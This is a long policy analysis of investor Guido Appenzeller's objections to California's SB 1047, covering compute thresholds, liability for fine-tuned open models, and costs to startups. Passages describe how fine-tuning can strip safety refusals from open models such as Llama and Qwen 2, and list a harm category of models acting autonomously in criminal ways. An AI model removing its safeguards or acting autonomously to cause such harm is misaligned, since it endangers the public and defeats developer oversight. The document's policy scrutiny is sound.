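# Guido Appenzeller's arguments against California's SB 1047

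## Appenzeller and the bill that passed the Senate, February to May 2024

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models and made them liable for breaching those duties. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an amended version on 29 September. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), opposed the bill. In 2024 he objected briefly that it would hold back open-source AI and academic research. In 2025 he argued at greater length, about laws of this type in general, that lawmakers should regulate what people do with AI models rather than how developers build them, because rules on building models burden startups most.

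Appenzeller came to investing from computer networking and security. The firm's profile of him, a16z's *Guido Appenzeller*, lists him as a member of the infrastructure investing team who works on AI, open source technology and chips. He has a physics degree from Karlsruhe and a doctorate from Stanford. He co-founded Voltage Security, which HP bought, and Big Switch Networks, which Arista bought, and then held senior technology and product jobs at VMware, Yubico and Intel. He was also a consulting assistant professor at Stanford from 2008 to 2010. According to a conference biography, ONUG's *Guido Appenzeller*, he led the team there that developed version 1.0 of OpenFlow, a standard that lets separate software control network switches. So he has first-hand knowledge of chips and shared technology, and he draws on both to explain why a law can't easily measure a model. He also invests in the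 kind of company he says such laws would burden, which is a reason to check his claims against the bill's text.

### What he is on record as saying

Appenzeller's only known statement about the bill from 2024 is a post from the day of the veto. He wrote that SB 1047 "would have severely restricted open source as well as academic research", but did not explain how. The wording comes from an aggregator's copy of the post. He has no known detailed statement from 2024 on liability or on derivative models (the bill's term for copies and modified versions of an existing model). His firm, a16z, published a detailed case in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, but the claims are those of his colleague Midha.

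Appenzeller's reasoning dates from 2025. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, published on 28 May, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argued that steep compliance costs on model development would hurt startups and leave a more concentrated market. Appenzeller and Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, later discussed the subject in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, an undated recorded conversation with a transcript. In it, Perault calls SB 53, a later California law on advanced AI, a "new disclosure statute". The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced that law on 29 September 2025, and the introduction dates the May article to "this summer". That puts the conversation in the last three months of 2025, a year after the veto.

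SB 1047 itself barely comes up. Appenzeller mentions a California "draft" once, as an example of a law that sorts models by the number of operations used in training. His arguments run roughly as follows:

- Chips keep getting faster, so any fixed number in a law is "just a time bomb" that will eventually catch hobbyists.
- A startup that builds on somebody else's open model can't tell how much training went into it, or whose training should count.
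- A typical AI startup might be seven people, most with computer science doctorates and none with a legal background. It may still have a lot of computing power. Writing an impact report would slow it down badly.
- US companies have slowed their open-source work partly because they fear lawsuits, while some of the best open models now come from China.
- A small model trained narrowly on one subject may be as dangerous as a large general one, so size is a poor guide to risk.
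- Existing law already reaches harmful uses. Appenzeller's example is image generators, whose operators filter out child sexual abuse material because they know the law will come after them.

He also conceded that he probably couldn't write a perfect law on AI research and development, and said he had "absolute sympathy" for lawmakers who find it hard.

Appenzeller was arguing against a type of law, and he and Perault had Europe and New York in mind as much as California. Applying his arguments to SB 1047 is fair because he named the California draft, but it is an inference and has to be made clause by clause. His numbers were also loose. He offered 10^23 operations as an illustration, and Perault replied that this was the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists the EU threshold for the most heavily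 regulated models as 10^25. California's was 10^26, a thousand times Appenzeller's figure.

### Open models, fine-tuning and compute thresholds

The AI models at issue are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. To train a model, the developer runs huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Training consists of arithmetic operations, and counting them gives a rough measure of its scale.

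A compute threshold is a legal cutoff for that count, and the law covers only models above it. Appenzeller puts the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about four quadrillion operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need about 790 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips would need about a month, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed throughout a training run.

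Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them as open models, which anyone may download, run and modify. For regulation, the difference is mostly in how much control the developer has after release. A company can cut off a customer or switch the model off if it only sells access, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually to adapt it to a narrower task. In a16z's conversation, Appenzeller described a startup that takes an open model and trains it on legal texts to make a model for lawyers. He said that the average startup in the firm's portfolio that develops its own model works this way, and that only the large laboratories build everything from scratch.

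Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who also opposed the bill, wrote in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) that nearly all academic AI research, including safety research, depends on open source. Appenzeller's remark about academic research is probably best read as a point about this dependence, since hardly any university was going to perform 10^26 operations itself. Any harm to academics would have come indirectly, if companies had stopped publishing the weights of their best models.

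### Wiener's case for the bill

Senator Scott Wiener's office set out the public argument for the bill in February, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. It argued that the most powerful future models could help people attack critical infrastructure, make novel biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, and that California should act because Congress was paralysed and President Biden's executive order on AI might not last. It said the duties would reach only a "small handful" of companies, since a model past the threshold would cost over $100 million to train and would be substantially more powerful than any in existence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, gave supporting statements.

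Wiener also said the bill would help the people Appenzeller thought it would hurt. It would create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups, and a council to advocate for safe open-source development. Some people in the startup world agreed at first. Eric Ries, co-founder of Answer.AI, praised the bill in Wiener's announcement for regulating small companies lightly, but by the end of April Answer.AI had published Howard's attack on the bill on its website.

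Wiener gave a more technical reason for the threshold in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April. A model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it, though its performance on any one task is harder to predict. Training the largest models so far had taken about 10^25 operations. Safety tests suggested that these models were not yet capable of the worst harms but showed "warning signs". Wiener therefore thought it made sense to start testing for those capabilities before release once training exceeded 10^26 operations.

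In late 2025, Appenzeller called the fear of an AI takeover "kind of funny" to anyone who used the models of the day, because they needed constant babysitting. But Wiener's case for the bill rested on the dangers of models a size or two larger, not existing ones, and the clumsiness of current models is weak evidence about larger ones.

### What the text required

The committee's analysis covers the text of 20 March. The version the Senate passed in May kept that text's main structure, with some new names and a broader scope.

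The bill applied to "covered models", which were models trained with more than 10^26 operations or that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. It did not yet set a minimum training cost. The $100 million in Wiener's announcement was an estimate of what a training run of that size would cost, and it became a legal condition only in the summer.

The bill included the performance test because training gets more efficient, and highly capable models would soon fall below a fixed threshold. Appenzeller worries instead that ordinary models will come to exceed the threshold. The performance test did not address that worry and arguably made it worse, since increasingly cheap models would match a given level of performance. The committee's staff thought the definition lacked clarity and asked who would choose the benchmarks. According to Hyperdimensional's *California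 Senate Passes SB 1047*, a hostile summary of the May text, the bill by then also covered models of "similar general capability" even if they scored lower, but did not define that phrase.

Business groups had put the substance of Appenzeller's broader points to the Legislature before the Senate voted. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which wrote that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year and that small models could be riskier than large ones. Appenzeller's 2025 versions of these points have more engineering detail.

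**The safety determination.** Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to one. A hazardous capability was the ability to help bring about a critical harm, the bill's term for the grave harms it addressed:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
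- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

The capability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. Appenzeller argued in 2025 that a model's clear answers about topics such as bioweapons come from material anyone could find by searching the internet. If he were right, such answers would not have counted under this clause, and a developer could have said so in its determination. The disagreement is over whether this would remain true for larger models and who should have to show it.

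Another part of the definition was harder on open models. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. A company that publishes its weights can't control who fine-tunes them, so it would have had to predict what skilled strangers might do. This is the best support in the spring text for Appenzeller's claim about open source.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model if it protected the model against theft and misuse, wrote a safety protocol and sent it to the state, and was able to carry out a full shutdown. Before releasing the model, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place against critical harms, including harms from derivative models, and place reasonable requirements on the people who made those models. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. It also had to report safety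 incidents within 72 hours and certify its compliance every year.

Hyperdimensional called this a "catch-22" for open models. By May, the determination had become a "limited duty exemption." A developer without the exemption would have to monitor users and shut the model down if necessary, which nobody can do with downloaded copies. To claim the exemption, the developer had to vouch for what strangers would do with the model. The objection is strong for a future open model with hazardous capabilities, but much weaker for one without them, because its developer could claim the exemption. The same summary also acknowledges that the bill would not have made any existing model unlawful. Later amendments narrowed the shutdown duty and changed how the bill distinguished derivative models.

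A new Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology would review the certifications, issue guidance and standards, publish anonymised incident reports and advise the Attorney General. Under the May text, it would also issue guidance by July 2026 on the technical thresholds for covered models. Hyperdimensional read this as a power to widen the law. The quoted text refers only to guidance "relevant to determining" what is covered, so it is unclear how far the Division could have changed which models the law covered.

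Under the bill, the Attorney General could seek a court order against a developer, up to deletion of the model and its weights. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. Courts could award damages to injured people or order a shutdown only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

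Developers had to certify the safety determination under penalty of perjury, which is a felony. This requirement alarmed critics more than almost anything else in the bill. Wiener answered that the charge was for "lying to the government", and the bill's text mostly supports him. A developer that made a good-faith error stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. Hyperdimensional argued that the Division would write the jury instructions for perjury trials and so decide what counted as a lie. The California Senate Judiciary Committee instead ties those instructions to lawsuits by injured people. The factors the newsletter quotes, such as whether following the protocol might have avoided "a particular harm", fit an injury case far better. Even so, a company of seven engineers would want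 a lawyer before signing a sworn statement about a model that doesn't exist yet.

Readers outside the industry disagreed about how serious these problems were. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* reported that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had read the text closely and found "a pretty good bill" that opponents were misrepresenting. Wiener accepted that some of the complaints were made in good faith. On 20 May, the day before the Senate vote, he was exploring changes to clarify that startups and academics who do not train the largest models from scratch would face no new requirements.

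## Liability for open models and their fine-tuned versions, May to August 2024

Under the bill the Senate passed in May, a company that published the weights of a very large model would have been responsible for versions of it that other people made. The case for Appenzeller's remark about open source on the day of the veto rests largely on this rule on derivative models. The rule changed three times between June and August, so the strength of the objection depends a lot on which version of the rule a critic had in mind.

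### Why a developer might keep its weights private

In July 2024, Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* illustrated the problem with Meta, the largest American publisher of open models. Meta trains its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove those refusals by fine-tuning. Meta probably can't prevent this, and it can't get the copies back. Ben Brooks, who was head of public policy at the image-generator company Stability AI, put downloads of Llama 3 at over eight million in a single month in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024). The bill's safety duties extended to the altered versions. A cautious lawyer who can't vouch for what millions of strangers will do would advise Meta not to publish, and the newsletter thought this might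 be the only way to comply.

Fine-tuning takes little compute, as the argument requires. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) gives the example of Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese open model that answered political questions along Communist Party lines and called Taiwan an inseparable part of China. Outside developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of its original training time. Their version called Taiwan a sovereign state with a disputed status and described the mass detention of Uyghurs, which the original had dismissed as a lie.

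Legislative staff who supported the bill had the same worry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, compared the amount of data used to train GPT-4 with the amount needed to change a model's behaviour. According to a leak that the staff did not fully trust, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of the training data. The draft made the original developer responsible for any fine-tuned version until the fine-tuning reached nearly a third of the original computing power, and the staff wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible."

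Both examples are about how a model behaves, and Howard's is about what it will say. Neither shows that a little fine-tuning can give a harmless model a dangerous skill, which would presumably take far more training. The difference matters because a developer can remove its own safeguards before release and test what the model can do without them. If the tests find nothing dangerous, the developer has much less reason to worry about light fine-tuning by others.

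### Appenzeller's counting question

In late 2025, Appenzeller discussed the subject as an investor in companies that fine-tune models. In an a16z conversation, he began with Linux, the free operating system that runs on his server. He said he would have no idea what the budget behind the server's open-source software was, because thousands of companies had contributed to Linux over decades. AI models are younger and their history is usually easier to trace, but he thought they were developing in the same way.

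He then asked how many training operations went into a model that a startup derives from an open one. The count could be the startup's own operations, the original trainer's, or the sum of the two. With a good base model, the sum would probably exceed many legal thresholds, however little the startup had added. The startup often can't work out the sum because it can't tell from the weights how much training the base model had. The base model's publisher may not know either, if it started from somebody else's model or used training data that another model generated.

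A company knows what it spent on its own changes to Linux, and a law can base a threshold on that amount, even though Appenzeller is right that nobody can put a price on Linux itself.

His complaint is also in some tension with the one about Meta, because a company that publishes weights wants responsibility to pass to whoever fine-tunes them, while a startup that fine-tunes wants it to stay with the publisher. On this point, the May text was very bad for Meta and very good for Appenzeller's startup, which had nothing to count. Every later change that relieved the publisher made some fine-tuners responsible, so the size of the cutoff mattered a great deal.

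### The rule in May, June, July and August

The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) includes the May wording that it replaced. The May version defined a derivative model as any modified or unmodified copy of another model, or a combination of a model with other software. The only exception was a model trained entirely independently. The bill set no limit on how much training a fine-tuner could add, so a rival could have taken Llama, spent several times Meta's budget on further training, and left Meta responsible for the result.

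Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who had defended the bill after a close reading, admitted before the June amendments that this clause was badly worded. He doubted that a court would hold an open developer responsible for something so unreasonable, but he saw no reason to take the chance. He also noticed that the clause gave large companies a way to shift their own duties onto others. He suggested a cutoff at 25 percent of the original model's computing power, or at 10^26 operations if that was lower.

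Under the June text, a model no longer counted as a derivative if its fine-tuning exceeded 25 percent of the original baseline. This made Appenzeller's point about the unknown baseline a legal problem, because a fine-tuner who doesn't know the baseline can't calculate 25 percent of it. The drafters evidently anticipated this, since they also required original developers to give fine-tuners enough information to calculate it. That would have helped startups using models from companies that complied with California law, but it would have done little for a startup using weights from a foreign laboratory that didn't comply.

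The Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations. Under the 3 July text, a copy fine-tuned with fewer operations than this remained a derivative of the original, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). In August Wiener added a second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, stressed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could change this amount.

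Suppose a company trains an open model with 2×10^26 operations for $150 million, which makes it a covered model under every version of the bill. One firm fine-tunes the model for $2 million. Another fine-tunes it for $12 million, using 4×10^25 operations. At the same price per operation, the first firm's $2 million would buy about 7×10^24 operations.

| Version of the bill | When the fine-tuner becomes responsible | Who answers for the $2 million version | Who answers for the $12 million version |
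|---|---|---|---|
| May | Never | Original developer | Original developer |
| 5 June | Above 25 percent of the original operations (here 5×10^25) | Original developer | Original developer |
| 3 July | From 3×10^25 operations | Original developer | The firm that fine-tuned it |
| August (final) | From 3×10^25 operations, if they also cost more than $10 million | Original developer | The firm that fine-tuned it |

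The first firm never had any duties. The second firm's work amounts to 20 percent of the original training, which is below the June cutoff but above the July one.

The table follows what the drafters evidently intended, but the final text had a flaw. AGORA's archive copy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), lists as derivatives the copies with up to 3×10^25 operations of fine-tuning "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the $2 million version. The clause confused professionals too. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, described fine-tuned derivatives as those above both limits, which the bill treated as new covered models. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, written in August, treated everything below the limits as the original developer's responsibility. Even on the literal reading, that developer's testing had to assess the risks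 of later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

The final text settled Appenzeller's counting question more than a year before he asked it, by having a firm that fine-tuned a covered model count its own operations and costs. Calvin's reason for the change was that an open model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release, and Appenzeller later gave almost the same reason for his objection. The fine-tuning limits applied only if the base model was itself a covered model, and a firm working from undocumented weights might still not know whether it was. This mattered only if the firm was about to spend more than $10 million on fine-tuning.

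The original developer remained responsible for inexpensive tampering, as in May. If cost is proportional to training time, a job like the one Howard described would cost about $45,000 on the $150 million model. Somebody could spend over 200 times as much and the original developer would still be responsible for the result. After the August amendments, this was Brooks's main remaining complaint. He overstated it by saying that developers had to "guarantee" their models against $10 million of modification by bad actors, when the bill by then required reasonable care.

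### What answering for a model meant

Apart from some whistleblower claims, only the Attorney General could sue under the final bill. The bill did not change other laws, so injured people could still bring ordinary negligence suits. The Attorney General could seek fines only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The caps on fines stayed at 10 and 30 percent, but were now based only on the cost of computing power. A court could award damages in addition to fines, and could order a developer to stop or correct a violation.

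The standard of conduct changed twice. In May, a developer that wanted the exemption from most duties had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. In June this became "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than certainty. The August amendments replaced that with reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible developer would take. A court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with similar companies' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks.

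The August amendments also specified how the model had to be linked to the harm. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. The original developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm, and not if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The words "ordinary person" narrowed this exclusion, so an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers, Calvin's example, would still count against the model.

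By the final vote, two provisions that had alarmed open developers had been removed or much reduced. In August, Wiener dropped the penalty of perjury and replaced the sworn certifications with statements of compliance to the Attorney General, though existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied. The shutdown duty now covered only copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. The June text had already limited it to computers held by the original developer or a data-centre operator, so it was already wrong by then to claim that open models couldn't comply because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. Mowshowitz called the limit a special exception for open models and worried that it left the public with no way to stop one in an emergency.

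Brooks was not reassured, because he expected juries to decide what "reasonable" meant, and only at trial. He thought few companies would publish weights under that uncertainty. Understanding AI had asked in July whether Meta could defend itself by pointing to a model's benefits, for instance if the same model that helped with a cyberattack also helped many more people to secure their systems. Mowshowitz answered that reasonable care weighs costs against benefits. Negligence law generally works that way, so he was probably right about the August text. But no court had applied the standard to the release of model weights, and company lawyers are reluctant to let their company be the test case.

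### Mowshowitz's defence

Mowshowitz replied to the open-source objection that a developer would be liable only if its model materially enabled a catastrophe and the developer had failed to take reasonable care. He argued that Meta would not be liable if criminals could have done the same damage with other tools. If they couldn't, and Meta had no reasonable way to prevent the damage, he thought Meta should not publish the model. He accepted that the bill might keep some open models off the market, and thought it should in those cases.

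He also argued that Meta would be liable for such a release anyway, under the ordinary duty not to be negligent. That argument helps him less than it seems to, because if ordinary law already deterred dangerous releases, the bill's deterrent was partly redundant. The bill did add a published safety protocol, yearly audits and an official with clear authority to sue. A company deciding whether to give away a $150 million model would consider all of these.

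Understanding AI and Mowshowitz mostly agreed on how the bill could stop some open releases, but they differed over how dangerous the models would be. The newsletter compared models to trucks, which people occasionally turn into bombs. It argued that truck makers couldn't certify that nobody would do this, and that banning trucks for that reason would be crazy. The comparison holds if large models mostly make familiar crimes somewhat easier, but not if one can guide an amateur through making a weapon that kills thousands. In the summer of 2024 nobody could show which kind of model would come next. The objection was therefore strong against the August text only for a future open model above the threshold, and mainly if tests found dangerous capabilities beneath its safeguards or couldn't rule them out.

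To get round the problem, Howard proposed that the law cover only deploying a model, which means running it in a working system, and not releasing it, which means handing over weights and code. This is close to Appenzeller's view that lawmakers should regulate use, and it would have freed open developers entirely. But once the weights are public, the person deploying the model may be a terrorist. Appenzeller argued in 2025 against restricting American models when foreign ones are easy to get, because "Bad guys don't tend to follow rules". The same objection applies to rules on use, which work well against companies that run image generators but not very well against somebody already planning mass murder.

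### Academic research

Appenzeller's veto-day post also said that the bill would have severely restricted academic research. This is wrong about the bill's direct effect, because an academic group would have had a developer's duties only if it spent more than $100 million training a model, or more than $10 million fine-tuning one that had cost somebody else more than $100 million to train. Mowshowitz thought neither would happen. The final bill also moved CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, towards the University of California, although the plan would have taken effect only if the state budget funded it.

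The indirect effect is harder to dismiss, because academics would have lost access to the weights of the strongest models if Meta had stopped publishing above the threshold. Researchers who have the weights can probe a model's internals, retrain it and share the altered version, which they can't do through a company's paid service. In the Qwen 2 experiment, for example, outsiders could change the model's political answers because Alibaba had published it. Mowshowitz replied that most academic work doesn't use the largest models because running them costs too much, and that Anthropic and others had been willing to work with the few academics who need access. This is fair for much research, but it lets the companies choose who studies their models and how.

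The bill would not have eliminated any open model available at the time. Meta said it trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, using 3.8×10^25 operations, well under half the bill's threshold. Understanding AI warned of a market in which the next generation of open models would be much weaker than closed ones. That would have been a loss to researchers, but "severely restricted" describes the pessimistic end of a forecast, and Appenzeller offered no evidence for it.

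### Did fear of liability hand the lead to China?

In late 2025 Appenzeller said that some of the best open models were coming from China, and that open-source work in the United States had slowed "in part because companies are starting to be worried about liability". The promotional text for *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026), an episode of the a16z Show podcast in which he took part, contains the stronger claim that regulatory fear "killed" American open-source development. Most of the episode's policy argument came from the guest, Beyang Liu of the software company Sourcegraph, so it shouldn't be credited to Appenzeller. The episode's summary also lists copyright alongside liability, but SB 1047 had nothing to do with copyright.

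SB 1047 never took effect, so it could have slowed American developers only through the fear that it, or something like it, would pass. The timing of model releases doesn't fit that explanation very well. Howard wrote in June 2024 that Qwen 2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, were generally stronger than Meta's Llama 3. Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, written that July by a critic of the bill, described a steady flow of Chinese open models and attributed it to practical matters such as Chinese laboratories' limited chips and the demand for fairly small models. Meta then released Llama 3.1 while the bill was still in the Assembly, and Understanding AI called it by far the most powerful open model yet. The pending bill evidently didn't stop Meta from releasing it, but this is weak evidence because the model was below the bill's threshold.

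Interconnects predicted that liability for future derivatives would make organisations warier of publishing weights, which supports Appenzeller's account of how liability would discourage open releases. But it also gave commercial reasons for companies to keep their best models closed, such as guarding trade secrets and selling a model as part of a larger product. Appenzeller named no company that had held back a model for fear of being sued.

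The gap he described exists. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, while the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Chinese developers thus led American ones in open models by about three months, more than two years after Newsom vetoed the bill. Fear of other liability laws may explain part of this lead, but these figures don't distinguish its effect from those of cost, copyright and commercial strategy.

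## Startups and the compute threshold, June to August 2024

Most of SB 1047's duties fell on developers of covered models, which Wiener expected to be a handful of very large firms. In his late-2025 conversation with Matt Perault for a16z, Appenzeller said that a rule lawmakers intend for very large companies can easily end up burdening startups, which lack the lawyers that large companies have to deal with it.

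### Small teams with large computing budgets

Appenzeller was describing companies whose board meetings he attends. They spend a good chunk of their investors' money on training, so a team of seven may use as much computing power as a much larger company. The founders have to hire someone or pay a firm to produce an impact report or deal with an outside auditor, while their competitors keep training. Some accept the delay, and others stay out of the regulated market. Appenzeller had heard founders say they would not expand to Europe for now. In a 2024 interview with a16z, his colleague Anjney Midha had made a similar complaint about SB 1047 itself, calling it a "regressive tax" on innovation.

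The economic argument is sound, because a safety report takes a fair amount of work however small the company is, and that work is a greater burden for a company of seven people than for Google. But the same is true of most regulation, and it counts against SB 1047 only if the bill would have applied to companies that small.

Perault asked why startups should be able to compete in building the most advanced models, and Appenzeller answered that startups drive innovation. He listed Google, Tesla, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and thought that all but Microsoft were startups or didn't exist 20 years ago. Amazon and Google were public companies by then, but his general point is fair. His answer also implies that he and Perault would object even to a threshold that covered exactly the most advanced models.

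Perault then objected that a team using enormous computing power might owe the public more care, whatever its size. Appenzeller replied that audits and impact assessments would massively slow a few doctoral students, while Meta or Google could simply hire lawyers. He explained why the duties would hurt a small team, but not why a small team with a powerful model should owe the public less care.

### The $100 million floor

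The amendments of 5 June turned Wiener's $100 million estimate into a legal condition. The bill would now cover a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer would assess the cost itself, as long as it did so reasonably.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on this floor when it called the bill's requirements "not onerous". Its staff said the requirements affected only models costing over $100 million in computing power and did not create exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models. Lawyers at Inside Global Tech also read the cost test as a way to exclude small companies' models.

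The staff's claim was slightly too broad, because under the text they proposed, a firm that fine-tuned a covered model heavily enough would also have become a developer, even if it spent much less than $100 million on computing. The August amendments added a separate $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Zvi Mowshowitz put both spending thresholds at the top of his August guide to the bill.

Most of the startups Appenzeller described would fall below the $10 million threshold. A company that adapts an open model for lawyers, for example, is very unlikely to spend that much on the adaptation.

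Appenzeller said that a couple of doctoral students sometimes raise more than $100 million, enough to train a model that some people would call frontier. If such a team had put more than $100 million of computing into a single model, SB 1047 would have required a written safety protocol before training began and, from 2026, an independent audit every year. If complying cost $2 million a year, that would be 2 percent of the computing bill, which investors could probably bear. The delay might hurt more, because one or two of the seven engineers would have to stop their work to write the protocol. So he had a point about these companies, but there can't have been many in 2024.

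### New York's $100 million

Perault also asked how soon startups reach $100 million in training costs, and Appenzeller said that some, which he didn't name, had done so within 12 months of being founded. They were discussing the RAISE bill, then pending in New York, rather than the floor in California's bill. Perault, describing the RAISE bill from memory, said it combined a limit of about $5 million for one model with a limit of $100 million for everything a company had spent on training. He pointed out that if a law adds up spending with no time limit, every startup will eventually reach the total.

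SB 1047 counted each model separately. A startup that trained five models for $25 million each would have spent $125 million, which is above the New York bill's threshold for total spending, but none of its models would have come near SB 1047's threshold. Appenzeller also asked what would happen if two companies that had spent $55 million each merged. Their combined spending might put them over the New York threshold, but they wouldn't cross SB 1047's because merging two companies doesn't merge their models.

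In their May 2025 article, Appenzeller and Perault also counted costs that California left out. They estimated that as much as 90 percent of a model's true cost comes before the final training run, in data preparation, experiments and failed attempts. Their example is a small model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek built from Meta's Llama. The final run probably cost under $1,000, while all the research behind the model, at both companies, cost closer to $1 billion.

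California's test was much closer to the first way of counting, because it included the cost of the computing power used to train the model but not salaries or data. The bill didn't specify whether failed runs counted, though the natural reading is that they didn't. If the 90 percent estimate is right, a startup that spent $100 million developing one model would have spent about $10 million on the final run, a tenth of the bill's $100 million threshold. Their own figures therefore suggest that SB 1047 would not have covered most of the startups Appenzeller was concerned about.

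### The "time bomb"

Appenzeller objected to any fixed compute threshold because of how fast chips improve. He said an AI chip from ten years earlier performed perhaps 4×10^12 operations a second, a thousandth of his figure for Nvidia's H100. A thousandfold gain in a decade means that speed doubles every year. He thought that once a hobbyist could pass the threshold on one chip, people would ignore the law or train models abroad.

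Other proposals have had a similar problem. Appenzeller and Perault recall that in 2023 the campaign group Pause AI wanted government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters. By 2025, that rule would have covered almost every developer with a competitive model.

Appenzeller's example of 10^23 operations is a thousandth of California's number, so at his rate of progress the problem would arrive a decade earlier. The example was presumably a mistake, since his May article gives the correct figures for the European Union and President Biden's executive order.

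NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations a second for the H100 chip, which matches his figure, but only for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. These are faster to process than 32-bit numbers but far less precise. For 32-bit numbers, the listed speed is 67 trillion. The 8-bit figure also assumes that the chip can skip many zeros. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a page from a university computing service, lists half that speed when the chip can't.

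Appenzeller didn't say what numerical precision his older figure referred to. If it was 32-bit, the standard for training at the time, the like-for-like gain is about 17-fold, and the rest of the thousandfold gain he cited comes from using lower-precision numbers and skipping zeros.

The mismatch hurts him less than it might seem to, because SB 1047 counted "integer or floating-point operations" of any precision. A developer that switched to 8-bit numbers would have reached 10^26 sooner in law as well as in practice. But chip designers can't keep shortening the numbers for long, so the next thousandfold gain will probably be harder to get than the last. (He erred in the other direction about Intel's first processor. By his own figures, the H100 is 40 billion times faster, not 10 million.)

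The table gives the time that one chip would need, running constantly at full speed and starting from his figure for the H100.

| Chip | 10^23 operations, thousandfold gain per decade | 10^26 operations, thousandfold gain per decade | 10^26 operations, 17-fold gain per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About ten months | About 790 years | About 790 years |
| Ten years later | About seven hours | About ten months | About 47 years |
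| Twenty years later | 25 seconds | About seven hours | About three years |

On Appenzeller's assumptions, a hobbyist could pass California's compute threshold in ten to twenty years. This is a correct objection to a threshold based on compute alone, including the one in the spring version of SB 1047.

The bill's $100 million cost floor removes this problem. It would have exempted a hobbyist who needed seven hours on one chip, unless that chip rented for more than $14 million an hour. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so eventually any developer that spent that much on a single model would pass 10^26 operations and be covered by the bill. The floor would also have risen with inflation from 2026.

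The state could also have changed the compute figure. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required the Government Operations Agency to update the thresholds for training and fine-tuning by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency could raise or lower them with the approval of a new nine-member board, but it could not change the dollar amounts. If it did nothing, the original thresholds would stay in force.

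Appenzeller and Perault doubt that any regulator can keep pace with AI. An agency could easily keep up with faster chips by doubling the compute threshold every year, but knowing which models are dangerous is much harder. In June, the Assembly committee's staff had worried that models trained with 10^26 operations might look harmless in five years, when models a thousand times larger existed, or that models trained with 10^25 might prove capable of critical harm.

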